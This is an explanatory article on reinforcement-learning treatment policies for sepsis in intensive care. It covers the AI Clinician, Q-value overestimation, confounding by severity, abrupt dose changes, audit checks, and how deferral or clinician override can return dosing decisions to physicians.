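# Clinician override and deferral in reinforcement-learning treatment policies for intensive care

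## Sepsis dosing, learned policies and the ways a clinician can take the decision back

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns a rule for making a series of decisions from the rewards that followed earlier ones. In intensive care, those decisions mostly concern drug doses. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of which looked for the best dose of a drug. The learned rule, called a policy, gives a treatment for each state a patient may be in. Liu and colleagues compare a policy to a clinical protocol, except that a policy can use more detail about the individual patient.

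A physician usually has the final say over treatment, so a policy's designers have to decide how to return the decision to that physician. In a deferral, the system hands over the decision when a measurable condition, called the trigger, is met. In an override, a clinician rejects or changes the system's recommendation. Researchers have worked on both mainly for dosing fluids and vasopressors in sepsis.

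### Sepsis and the SOFA score

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that arises when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) set the criteria that most sepsis datasets now follow. An infected patient has sepsis when the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score rises by two points or more, which is associated with hospital mortality above 10%. In septic shock, the more dangerous form, the patient needs a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels) to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or more, and blood lactate stays above 2 mmol/L despite adequate fluid. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

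The SOFA score gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24, where higher is worse. It was designed to describe organ dysfunction, not to predict death, as *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) points out, although it does track mortality. The circulation points depend partly on treatment. A mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg scores one point, noradrenaline at up to 0.1 µg per kg of body weight per minute scores three, and higher doses score four. A policy that raises the noradrenaline dose can therefore raise the SOFA score, which matters if SOFA is used as a trigger.

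An updated version of the SOFA score, SOFA-2, came out in 2025 with new thresholds for the lungs, circulation and kidneys. According to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, the new total is higher than the old one in 11% of cases and lower in others. A cut-off set on the original score may therefore pick out different patients on the new one.

### Why the right doses are in dispute

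Sepsis lowers blood pressure and reduces blood flow to the organs. Physicians treat it with intravenous fluid, which fills the circulation, and with vasopressors, usually starting with noradrenaline. Too little of either leaves the organs short of blood. Too much fluid accumulates in the body and can cause organ failure, while too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

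Sepsis guidelines give a target blood pressure and a drug to start with, but clinicians titrate the dose for each patient at the bedside. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline effort, suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kg in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence. If the patient still shows poor blood flow after that, it suggests either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, again with low certainty. It recommends an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mmHg, with moderate certainty, and suggests 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or over.

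Trials have not settled how to dose fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that recent trials found little difference between liberal and restrictive early fluids. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) lists the questions that remained open after decades of research: how much fluid an individual needs, who needs a vasopressor and when to start it, how to balance the two, and which targets to pursue. Practice varies widely as a result.

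Uncertainty about the right dose is the reason for trying machine learning in sepsis treatment, but it also makes the learned policy hard to check. A system that reads X-rays can be checked against a known diagnosis, whereas the correct dose of noradrenaline for a patient at a given moment is usually unknown. A disagreement between the policy and the physician therefore does not by itself show which of them was wrong.

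### The dosing problem as a learning problem

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers divide each patient's stay into steps, usually of four hours. At each step, the patient is in a state, receives a treatment (the action) and moves to a new state. Here, the reward comes at the end of the stay.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced the usual set-up in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They took 48 variables per patient, including vital signs, laboratory values and demographics, and averaged or summed each one over four hours. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar results into 750 states. Each action is a pair of dose levels, one for the total fluid and one for the highest vasopressor rate in the four hours. Both have five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. Level 1 means no drug, and the other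 four levels are quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave.

| Level | Intravenous fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min, as noradrenaline) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The top levels have no upper limit, so a patient on 0.5 µg/kg/min and one on 1 µg/kg/min count as having had the same treatment. The dose that counts as the highest level also varies between papers. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which covers the same system, puts the maximum vasopressor dose at more than 0.65 µg/kg/min.

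Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a four-hour time step is coarse, but defended it as a compromise between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested steps from one to eight hours. Shorter steps gave higher estimated returns, but steps of one or two hours left many values missing. A four-hour step also limits deferral, because a system that reads the patient's state every four hours can hand over the decision only that often, and averaging may hide a short, deep fall in blood pressure.

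The 2018 design gives a reward of +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with no rewards during treatment. Rewarding good blood pressure during treatment would give the algorithm more to learn from, but Komorowski and colleagues decided against it because trials have found that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can worsen long-term survival.

These policies are all learned from stored records, because nobody would allow an algorithm to try bad doses of noradrenaline on patients to see what happens. The records show only what clinicians chose to do, called the clinician policy, and what happened to those patients. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) identifies the central difficulty as the fact that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the record captures only partly. If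 physicians reserve the highest vasopressor doses for patients who are already dying, the records alone will not show how much of the mortality is due to the drug.

### Q-values and the Bellman update

Most of these systems choose a dose by comparing Q-values. The Q-value of a treatment in a state is the expected total future reward of giving that treatment once and following a stated policy afterwards. Richard Bellman's equation ties the value at one step to the values at the next:

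$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the treatment, $T$ the probability of each next state $s'$, $R$ the reward for reaching $s'$ and $\pi$ the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, 0.99 in the 2018 design, makes a later reward count slightly less than an immediate one. No further value accrues after the patient dies or goes home.

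In a hypothetical example, a patient has two dosing decisions left, four hours apart. At the second, a moderate vasopressor dose gives an 80% chance of survival and a high dose 60%, so the moderate dose is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 and the high dose 20. Nine in ten patients given a moderate dose at the first decision survive to the second. That first dose has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.99 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 43.5 if the policy gives the moderate dose again at the second decision, but 0.9 × 0.99 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 7.8 if it gives the high dose.

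The two calculations use the same patient and the same first dose, and differ only in the later decision. A Q-value calculated as if the policy will keep making the decisions is therefore the wrong value to use for a patient whose physician will take over four hours later.

An algorithm that works from records does not know these probabilities. It can approach the answer one record at a time with the Bellman update:

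$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each record moves the estimate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the estimate starts at 0. If the first patient reaches the second decision alive, the target is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 and the estimate rises to 5.9. A second such patient raises it to 11.3. If the third patient dies after the first dose, the target is −100 and the estimate drops to 0.2. The estimate settles near 43.5 over thousands of records, but after five or six it depends mostly on which patients happened to be in the file.

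The learned values depend on which next treatment, $a'$, goes into the target. If the target uses the treatment that the clinicians gave next, the algorithm estimates the value of the clinician policy. Using the treatment with the highest current Q-value instead moves the algorithm towards the policy that is best according to its own estimates, and any overestimate feeds back into the values of earlier steps.

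### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, the 2018 system built at Imperial College London with American partners, is the starting point for most later work on sepsis. The team trained it on 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals. They built 500 versions and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. In the test hospitals its estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians, on the scale from −100 to +100. The estimate came from records, and no physician had treated anyone by the policy. The policy called for less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

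As a safeguard, the team excluded any transition that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, so that the policy would choose among actions clinicians really take. The filter is loose. The team reported in 2019 that more than 5% of clinicians had made the recommended choice in 513 of the 750 states, which means that 5% or less had done so in the other 237. Policies learned under such a rule can still recommend overdoses. In the same document, the team called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. A prospective evaluation was under way by 2023, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). Later designs, including Wu and colleagues', replace the table of 750 states with a neural network that takes the readings directly, but many keep the 25 actions.

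### Three points at which a clinician can enter

Clinicians can apply their judgement while the policy is being trained, while it is running, or after it has made a recommendation. Papers describe all three as keeping a human in the loop, although in the first case there may be no human involved when the patient is treated.

WD3QNE, designed by Wu and colleagues, uses clinicians' decisions to constrain what the algorithm learns during training. The Bellman target uses the treatment that clinicians gave next if the patient is mildly ill (a SOFA score below 5), and the algorithm's own estimates otherwise. Wu and colleagues chose this split because earlier work had found that mildly ill patients survived more often the closer a learned policy came to what their clinicians did. That work had found no such pattern among severely ill patients, for whom the best treatment is less settled. Once trained,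 WD3QNE gives a dose for every patient and does not defer to the clinician in either group.

Festor and colleagues had clinical experts define four hazardous situations, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure is already high. During training, they subtracted 30 points of reward whenever a recorded treatment matched one. The retrained policy chose hazardous treatments at 18,929 of 984,269 decision points, compared with 20,079 for the original AI Clinician and 21,489 for the human clinicians. The penalty reduced hazardous choices but left most of them. This is consistent with Zhao's warning that a hard clinical exclusion should not exist only as a large negative reward, because an optimiser can accept the penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere. A builder who needs a guarantee has to enforce the rule outside the reward, by blocking prohibited outputs.

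At run time, the system can defer to a physician who is free to act, provided a computer can evaluate the trigger for deferral before the system issues a dose. The trigger might be a severity score, an estimated risk of death, a shortage of similar patients in the records, or a forecast that the clinician will do better. Because the handover comes before any recommendation, a well-built system can let the physician decide without first seeing its suggested dose.

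An override happens after the recommendation is already on the screen. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied overrides in a simulated ward by asking physicians whether they would stop a recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This safeguard depends on the physician's ability to notice a problem, but the physician has already seen the recommendation, which can influence their judgment. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors who saw an AI suggestion prescribed significantly different doses from doctors who saw the same patients without one.

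Overrides also change what needs evaluating. Zhao observes that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore advice, so the treatment patients receive comes from a joint policy of human and machine. The AI Clinician's estimated value covers only the machine's policy. Zhao asks that studies state when clinicians can override the advice and how the analysis handles overrides. This is a fair first test of any paper that promises human oversight.

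### Two meanings of "critical"

In medicine, "critical" describes the patient. *The burden of critical illness among adults in a Swedish region* uses a typical definition, in which a critically ill patient has failing vital organs, is likely to die soon without care, and could still recover.

In reinforcement learning the word describes a decision. A state is critical if much depends on which action comes next. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts this on a scale from 0, where every action leads to the same expected return, to 1, where the returns differ greatly. Its example is a driving lesson in which the teacher tells the student to watch out for an obstacle without saying what to do about it. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give a formula. A state is critical when the best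 Q-value exceeds the average Q-value over all actions by more than a threshold $t$:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t$$

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the same idea by how much reward an agent can expect to lose if it takes several random actions in a row. They propose using this measure to decide when to call a human overseer.

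The two meanings can rank patients in opposite order. A dying patient might have 25 possible treatments with an average Q-value of −70, the best of them at −68. The gap is 2, so by Huang and colleagues' formula the choice of treatment hardly matters. For a mildly ill patient, 20 treatments might be worth 80 and the five with the highest vasopressor level −20. The average is then 60 and the gap is 20, so this patient has far more to lose from a wrong dose despite being far less sick.

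The formula can miss dangerous dosing decisions. If only one treatment in 25 is disastrous, with a value of −100, and the other 24 are worth 80, the average is still 72.8 and the gap only 7.2. The formula measures how much worse a random choice would be on average than the best one, whereas the worry in a hospital is that the policy will pick the disastrous treatment. The formula also uses the same Q-values that produced the recommendation, so if those are wrong, it may fail to flag a state exactly when the dose is wrong. Huang and colleagues recognise this case and say that a person who sees a critical state the policy has not identified should take control at once.

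### An invented patient

A hypothetical patient has sepsis, a SOFA score of 9, a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg and a lactate of 4.2 mmol/L. She is receiving low-dose noradrenaline, within level 2 of the grid. A learned policy recommends level 5, the highest vasopressor level.

If she has already had adequate fluid, she meets the criteria for septic shock. Her pressure is below the guideline target, so more noradrenaline is reasonable. But the size of the increase the policy recommends, from at most 0.08 to more than 0.45 µg/kg/min, should make a physician hesitate, because it is over five times the dose. Giving more fluid, or increasing the dose by less and reassessing in half an hour, would also be defensible.

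Neither of the training-time designs would have restrained this recommendation. Her SOFA score of 9 is above the cut-off in WD3QNE, so the clinicians' next treatment does not set the target for her state. Festor and colleagues' penalties for hazardous doses apply at pressures of 55 mmHg or below and 75 mmHg or above, and hers is between the two. She is critically ill, but whether her next dose is a critical decision depends on how far apart the 25 Q-values are, which her SOFA score does not measure.

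## Finding where a learned policy doses too much or too little

The advice to raise the hypothetical patient's noradrenaline more than fivefold could reflect a real pattern in the records or an error in what the policy learned from them. Developers need to know which before deciding when the policy should defer to a clinician, because it has to defer where its advice is wrong. A single learned sepsis policy may give too much vasopressor to mildly ill patients and too little to the sickest.

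A policy's estimated value does not show where it doses too much or too little. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, rebuilt the AI Clinician on 20,496 intensive-care stays and also scored a policy that never gives drugs. On a scale from −100 to +100, the best no-drug run scored 92.9, while the clinicians reached at most 53.3. No physician would withhold fluids and vasopressors from every patient with septic shock, so an audit has to examine the doses directly.

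### Why the highest Q-value often belongs to a rare dose

Every Q-value learned from records contains random error, and the error is larger when fewer patients received the dose. An algorithm that recommends the dose with the highest Q-value therefore tends to pick one whose Q-value is too high by chance.

In a hypothetical state with one decision left, the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. Clinicians have used all five vasopressor levels in that state, but only three patients received the highest.

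| Vasopressor level | Patients | True chance of survival | True value | Survivors in the records | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 75% | 50 | 298 | 49 |
| 2 | 200 | 80% | 60 | 162 | 62 |
| 3 | 100 | 78% | 56 | 77 | 54 |
| 4 | 50 | 70% | 40 | 36 | 44 |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 20 | 3 | 100 |

The first four estimates are within four points of the true values. The fifth is 80 points too high, and the algorithm acts on it. Giving a patient level 5 instead of level 2 lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 60%.

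Three patients who each have a 60% chance of survival will all survive in 0.6³, or 21.6%, of data sets, so this result is not rare. The estimate for level 5 averages exactly 20 over many data sets, so it is unbiased until the algorithm takes the maximum. The algorithm recommends level 5 if all three patients survive, but picks another dose if all three die, because the estimate then drops to −100. In a system with 750 states like this one, it would recommend the worst dose in about 162 of them.

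The error also spreads to earlier treatments. With a discount factor of 0.99, a treatment that leads to this state gets a Bellman target of 99 instead of the correct 59.4, so the algorithm overrates that treatment too.

The AI Clinician's filter for rare transitions, which Komorowski and colleagues relied on in their 2019 reply to critics, would remove level 5 here. But the filter only reduces the problem, because five patients are enough to pass it, and five patients who each have a 60% chance of survival will all survive 7.8% of the time.

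Filtering out rare transitions can also introduce an error if the filter counts each combination of state, treatment and next state separately. Suppose nine patients received a dose, and six moved to the same healthier state while three died. If the filter keeps the six and drops the three, the remaining data will show no deaths after that dose. An auditor should compare the outcomes for each dose before and after filtering.

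The problem is harder to see with neural networks, because a network produces a Q-value for every dose in every state, whereas a table of states has no entry for a dose that nobody received. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, call Q-values for doses that nobody received extrapolations, and point out that maximisation tends to select exactly the treatments that cannot be checked against the records. They describe three remedies used in training: lowering the values of rarely recorded treatments, restricting the policy to treatments like the recorded ones, and never using the value of an unrecorded treatment in the Bellman target.

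Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, used the first of these. They added a penalty to the network's ordinary training loss, $L_{0}$:

$$L(\theta)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q_\theta(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,Q_\theta(s,a)\Big]+L_{0}(\theta)$$

The first term in the brackets is close to the largest Q-value in the state. The second is the average Q-value of the doses in the records, $D$. In the five-dose example, these terms are about 100 and 53, so the penalty is 47 times the weight $\alpha$, which Kaushik and colleagues set to 0.1. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the value of level 5 and raising the values of the common doses. This pulls the policy towards the doses clinicians gave, whether or not those doses were right.

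### How far learned doses differ from clinicians' doses

Most learned sepsis policies recommend vasopressors far more often than clinicians give them. In Drudi and colleagues' data, clinicians gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time. They gave neither vasopressors nor intravenous fluids 25% of the time, compared with 15% for the rebuilt AI Clinician and 12% for the policy with the highest estimated value.

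Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, and Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, both found a larger gap with neural networks. Lu and colleagues trained policies on 7,956 patients, using two kinds of network, LSTM and GRU, to summarise each patient's history.

| Policy | Time on a vasopressor, clinicians | Time on a vasopressor, learned policy |
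|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician (2018) | 17% | 30% |
| Jia and colleagues | 15% | 38% |
| Lu and colleagues, LSTM, 1-hour steps | 16% | 60% |
| Lu and colleagues, GRU, 1-hour steps | 16% | 77% |

The gap was narrower in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where 10.7% of patients received vasopressors in the first two hours after onset and the learned policy would have given them to 14.1%.

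Some of the extra vasopressor that the AI Clinician recommends may be appropriate. Komorowski and colleagues point out that most of the patients for whom it recommended a vasopressor would have received less than 0.22 µg/kg/min, and they cite a 2019 trial in which early noradrenaline improved control of shock. They also accept that this first model could have learned some wrong decisions. An auditor can therefore use differences between the model's doses and clinicians' doses to find cases to review, but not as proof that the model is wrong.

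*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses three measures of how a policy's dosing differs from clinicians': how often the policy picks the clinician's dose, the probability it gives to that dose, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of doses. If a policy always gives one dose per state, its KL divergence from the clinicians is minus the natural logarithm of the share of clinicians who gave that dose. The divergence is 3.0 if 5% of them gave it and 0.7 if half did. None of these measures shows whether the policy gives more or less than the clinicians.

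Averages across all patients can hide both overdosing and underdosing. When Lu and colleagues split their results by SOFA score, the learned policies were five to seven times as likely as physicians to give a vasopressor to patients scoring below 5. In high-risk patients, physicians commonly gave the maximum dose of both drugs, and the learned policies rarely did.

Averaging dose differences over a patient's stay causes a similar problem. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that in one of their plots, a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as having followed the policy exactly. An audit should add up the absolute differences instead.

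### Too little treatment for the sickest

Physicians give the most treatment to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. If the algorithm cannot distinguish these patients from healthier ones, the treatment looks harmful. This is called confounding by severity of illness. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) that this confounding biases learned policies against aggressive treatment.

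In a hypothetical example, clustering assigns 100 patients in shock and 100 patients not in shock to the same state. A high vasopressor dose helps the patients in shock and makes no difference to the others.

| | High vasopressor dose | No vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| In shock | 54 of 90 survive (60%) | 4 of 10 survive (40%) |
| Not in shock | 9 of 10 survive (90%) | 81 of 90 survive (90%) |
| Whole state | 63 of 100 survive (63%) | 85 of 100 survive (85%) |

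The algorithm has access to only the bottom row, so it recommends no vasopressor for any patient in this state. For a patient in shock, that lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 40%. More data would not help, because a million patients treated the same way would give the same percentages.

Liu and colleagues tried to keep such patients apart. They used canonical correlation analysis on 21,189 stays to find the weighted combinations of measurements most closely related to the treatment given, survival and whether the patient had sepsis or septic shock. They then grouped patients into 200 states by the top five combinations.

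To check the result, they looked at the 15 states with the most septic shock and compared the vasopressor doses clinicians gave to patients with and without shock. With ordinary clustering, the median doses in the two groups were far apart, which means clinicians were acting on information missing from the state. With the new method, the medians were much closer. Anyone building a policy can run this check without estimating the policy's value. Even with the improved states, the learned policy recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than clinicians gave them.

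### When to expect each error

Overestimation biases the policy toward whichever dose is rare in a given kind of patient. In mildly ill patients, that is usually a high vasopressor dose, so the policy overtreats them. In the sickest patients, it may be a low dose, in which case the policy undertreats them.

Kaushik and colleagues saw this pattern at SOFA scores above 15, where physicians gave high vasopressor doses and an ordinary Q-network recommended low ones. The network with the conservative penalty recommended high doses, as the physicians had. The researchers attribute the ordinary network's behaviour to scarce data, but the experiment cannot rule out confounding, because the penalty moves a policy towards clinicians' choices whatever the cause of the gap.

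Confounding usually leads to undertreatment, but it can lead to overtreatment if the state leaves out past treatment. Lu and colleagues explain that patients who have already had a lot of fluid or vasopressor tend to do worse and to be given less from then on. If the state omits those earlier doses, higher current doses appear to improve outcomes. When Lu and colleagues removed treatment history from the state, average recommended doses rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 for fluids. The LSTM policy then recommended a vasopressor at every time point.

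To separate the effects of chance and confounding, a builder can retrain the policy on resampled sets of patients. A recommendation that rests on a few lucky outcomes will often change from one sample to the next, while one that comes from confounding will usually stay the same. Liu and colleagues warn that resampling cannot detect this kind of bias.

### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

A dose that is reasonable by itself can be dangerous if it differs too much from the previous one. The body clears half of a dose of noradrenaline within minutes, so a sudden increase can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually, but nothing makes a policy do so if it bases each dose only on the patient's current state.

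Jia and colleagues measured the largest one-step change in vasopressor dose for each of 2,160 test patients, using the median dose of each level. The largest possible change, between no vasopressor and the top level, is 0.786 µg/kg/min. It occurred in 57 patients (2.6%) under the clinicians' treatment and in 756 (35%) under the learned policy.

To reduce these jumps, Jia and colleagues added the change from the previous dose to the state and penalised any change above 0.75 µg/kg/min during training. The share of patients with a maximum jump fell to 7.87%, still three times the clinicians' rate. Time on a vasopressor fell from 38% to 24%.

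The threshold is too high for the penalty to cover a rise from level 2 to level 5, like the one recommended for the invented patient, which is 0.746 µg/kg/min when measured between medians.

The usual checks would have favoured the more dangerous policy. Its estimated value was 10.9, compared with 8.07 for the modified policy and 7.16 for the clinicians. For both learned policies, mortality was lowest among patients whose clinicians had given doses close to the recommended ones. Jia and colleagues took this as support for each policy, but a policy can evidently show this pattern and still recommend frequent large jumps in dose.

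### Design choices that change the doses

Lu and colleagues also retrained the policy several times, changing only the random starting point. Across the resulting policies, the share of time with no vasopressor ranged from 27% to 48%. Their estimated values were similar, so the estimates could not be used to choose between policies that would treat patients very differently. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same across many reasonable designs and giving only those to experts for review.

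The choice of reward also affects the doses a policy recommends. One version rewarded for long-term survival gave the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues added a reward at each step for lowering the predicted risk of death. The average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 mL per four hours, and the share of clinicians' decisions that the policy rejected fell from 69.9% to 64.0%.

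Longer time steps also change a policy's doses. When Lu and colleagues went from one-hour to four-hour steps, the LSTM policy's vasopressor use rose from 60% to 71% of steps. Part of that rise comes from the counting, because a longer step is more likely to contain a dose, which is also why the clinicians' use rose from 16% to 26%. The change in the policy is clearer for fluids, where its use of the top level rose from 13% to 32% while the clinicians' rose only from 10% to 13%.

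A long time step can also mix up cause and effect, since a blood pressure that the drug has already raised may be averaged into the state that supposedly led to the dose. Lu and colleagues avoided this by moving measurements taken after a treatment into the next step.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays. Their algorithm considered only doses that clinicians were reasonably likely to give. Policies were most stable when the estimate of the clinicians' behaviour was fixed before training, and among these policies, those with steps of one or two hours did best overall.

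On test data in four-hour steps, the four policies scored only slightly higher than clinicians, at 94.4 to 94.9 against 94.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Sun and Tang note that the learned dose distributions still differ substantially from the clinicians', which may limit the policies' clinical use. Shorter steps are worth trying for a system that has to defer quickly, but these results do not show that shorter steps make the doses safer.

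### Calculating what a policy will do

An audit on records applies the policy to patients whom clinicians treated, so it does not show what would happen to a patient treated under the policy from start to finish. A model of the disease can partly fill that gap. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model. Gross applied it to ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark with 716 patient states and 25 treatments, built from about 17,000 patient records.

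The COOL-MC tool starts from the first state, looks up the policy's dose, finds every state that could follow, and repeats this until it has covered all the states the policy can reach. It labels each state with clinical conditions, such as a SOFA score in the top quarter. A user can then ask, for example, how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure.

In this model, the best possible policy gives a survival probability of 0.8751 and the worst gives 0.633. Gross trained a policy that reached the maximum. Under that policy, 54% of patients received the top fluid level without a vasopressor at some point, and 10% received the top level of both fluid and vasopressor.

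The analysis also found a weakness that the survival figure did not show. In 93.4% of states, the most important input to the policy's decision was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient. Lu and colleagues found that leaving out treatment history led to overtreatment, but a policy that includes it may rely on it too heavily.

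These probabilities are exact for the model, but how well they apply to patients depends on the model's accuracy. The model's transition probabilities come from hospital records, so any confounding in the records carries over. The tool also handles only policies that depend only on the current state, so checking for dose jumps requires including the previous dose in that state.

### A short audit list

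A builder can run these three checks on patients kept out of the training data:

- Compare the policy's doses with the clinicians' separately for SOFA scores below 5, from 5 to 15 and above 15. For each drug, count how often each side gives nothing and how often it gives the top level. Repeat this for several random starting points.
- Find each patient's largest rise and largest fall in vasopressor, in µg/kg/min. Measure from the dose the patient is actually receiving as well as from the policy's previous recommendation, because a physician may have changed the dose in between.
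- For every recommendation, count how many similar patients received that dose and how many of them survived, before any filtering. A very low count is a possible trigger for deferral. Where the count is high, check whether clinicians gave different doses to patients with and without shock in the same state.

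## Triggering clinician control by a severity score

Lu and colleagues' learned policies gave vasopressors too readily to patients with low SOFA scores and rarely gave the sickest patients the highest doses. If a policy's errors depend on severity, a severity score could determine when a clinician should be in control. Sepsis datasets usually include the SOFA score, physicians know it, and a threshold is easy to program.

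WD3QNE, by Wu and colleagues, is the best-known sepsis policy with a severity-score threshold. Its rule applies to mild illness (a SOFA score below 5) and only during training, so the finished system never hands control to a physician.

### How the training rule works

WD3QNE stands for Weighted Dueling Double Deep Q-Network with embedded human Expertise. It has two neural networks that estimate Q-values. Training adjusts the main network with every batch of records, while the target network is an older copy that training refreshes every 30 batches. The main network learns by moving the Q-value of each recorded treatment towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The SOFA score decides how the algorithm values that next state:

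$$\text{target}=\begin{cases} r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{clin}};\omega^-) & \text{if SOFA}<5\\[4pt] r+\gamma\,\big[\,p\,M+(1-p)\,D\,\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a'_{\text{clin}}$ is the treatment that clinicians gave next, and $\omega^-$ marks values from the target network. $M$ is the target network's highest value across treatments in the next state. $D$ is the target network's value for the treatment that the main network ranks highest.

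Wu and colleagues mix $M$ and $D$ because they expect the two to err in opposite directions. $M$, as a maximum, tends to be too high, and they argue that $D$ tends to be too low. The weight $p$ depends on how large each value is as a share of the total over all treatments:

$$\varphi=\frac{M}{\sum_a Q(s',a;\omega^-)},\qquad \sigma=\frac{D}{\sum_a Q(s',a;\omega^-)},\qquad p=\frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\sigma}$$

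Suppose there are only five treatments. The target network assigns them values of 10, 12, 15, 9 and 4, and the main network ranks the second treatment highest. The values add up to 50, so $\varphi$ is 15/50 = 0.30 and $\sigma$ is 12/50 = 0.24. The weight $p$ is 0.30/0.54, or about 0.56, and the mixed value is 0.56 × 15 + 0.44 × 12, or about 13.7. If the SOFA score were below 5 and clinicians had given the first treatment next, the algorithm would use 10 instead.

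The published equation for $\sigma$ has an ambiguous denominator. Read literally, it sums $D$ once for each treatment, which would give $\sigma = 1/5$, $p = 0.60$ and a mixed value of 13.8. Anyone rebuilding the model should check the equation against the released code.

On the first reading, the total cancels and $p$ is $M/(M+D)$. $M is never lower than $D$, so $p$ is at least 0.5 when both are positive, and the mix favours the estimate that tends to be too high. If both networks rank the same treatment highest, $M$ equals $D$ and mixing them changes nothing. Wu and colleagues report that $p$ ended up close to 0.5, as would happen if the two networks mostly agreed.

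### Negative Q-values

The weight formula works as intended only if the Q-values are positive. WD3QNE's reward is 24 for survival and −24 for death, so the Q-values in a dying patient's state can be negative.

| Highest value, $M$ | Value of the main network's choice, $D$ | Weight $p$ | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 0.56 | 13.7 |
| −5 | −10 | 0.33 | −8.3 |
| 6 | −4 | 3 | 26 |
| 4 | −6 | −2 | −26 |

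When both values are negative, the mix gives more weight to the lower one instead of the higher one. When one is positive and the other negative, $p$ falls outside the range from 0 to 1 and the result is no longer an average. In the third row, neither estimate is above 6, yet the algorithm would use 26, which is more than the reward for survival. If $M$ and $D$ are equal and opposite, the formula divides by zero.

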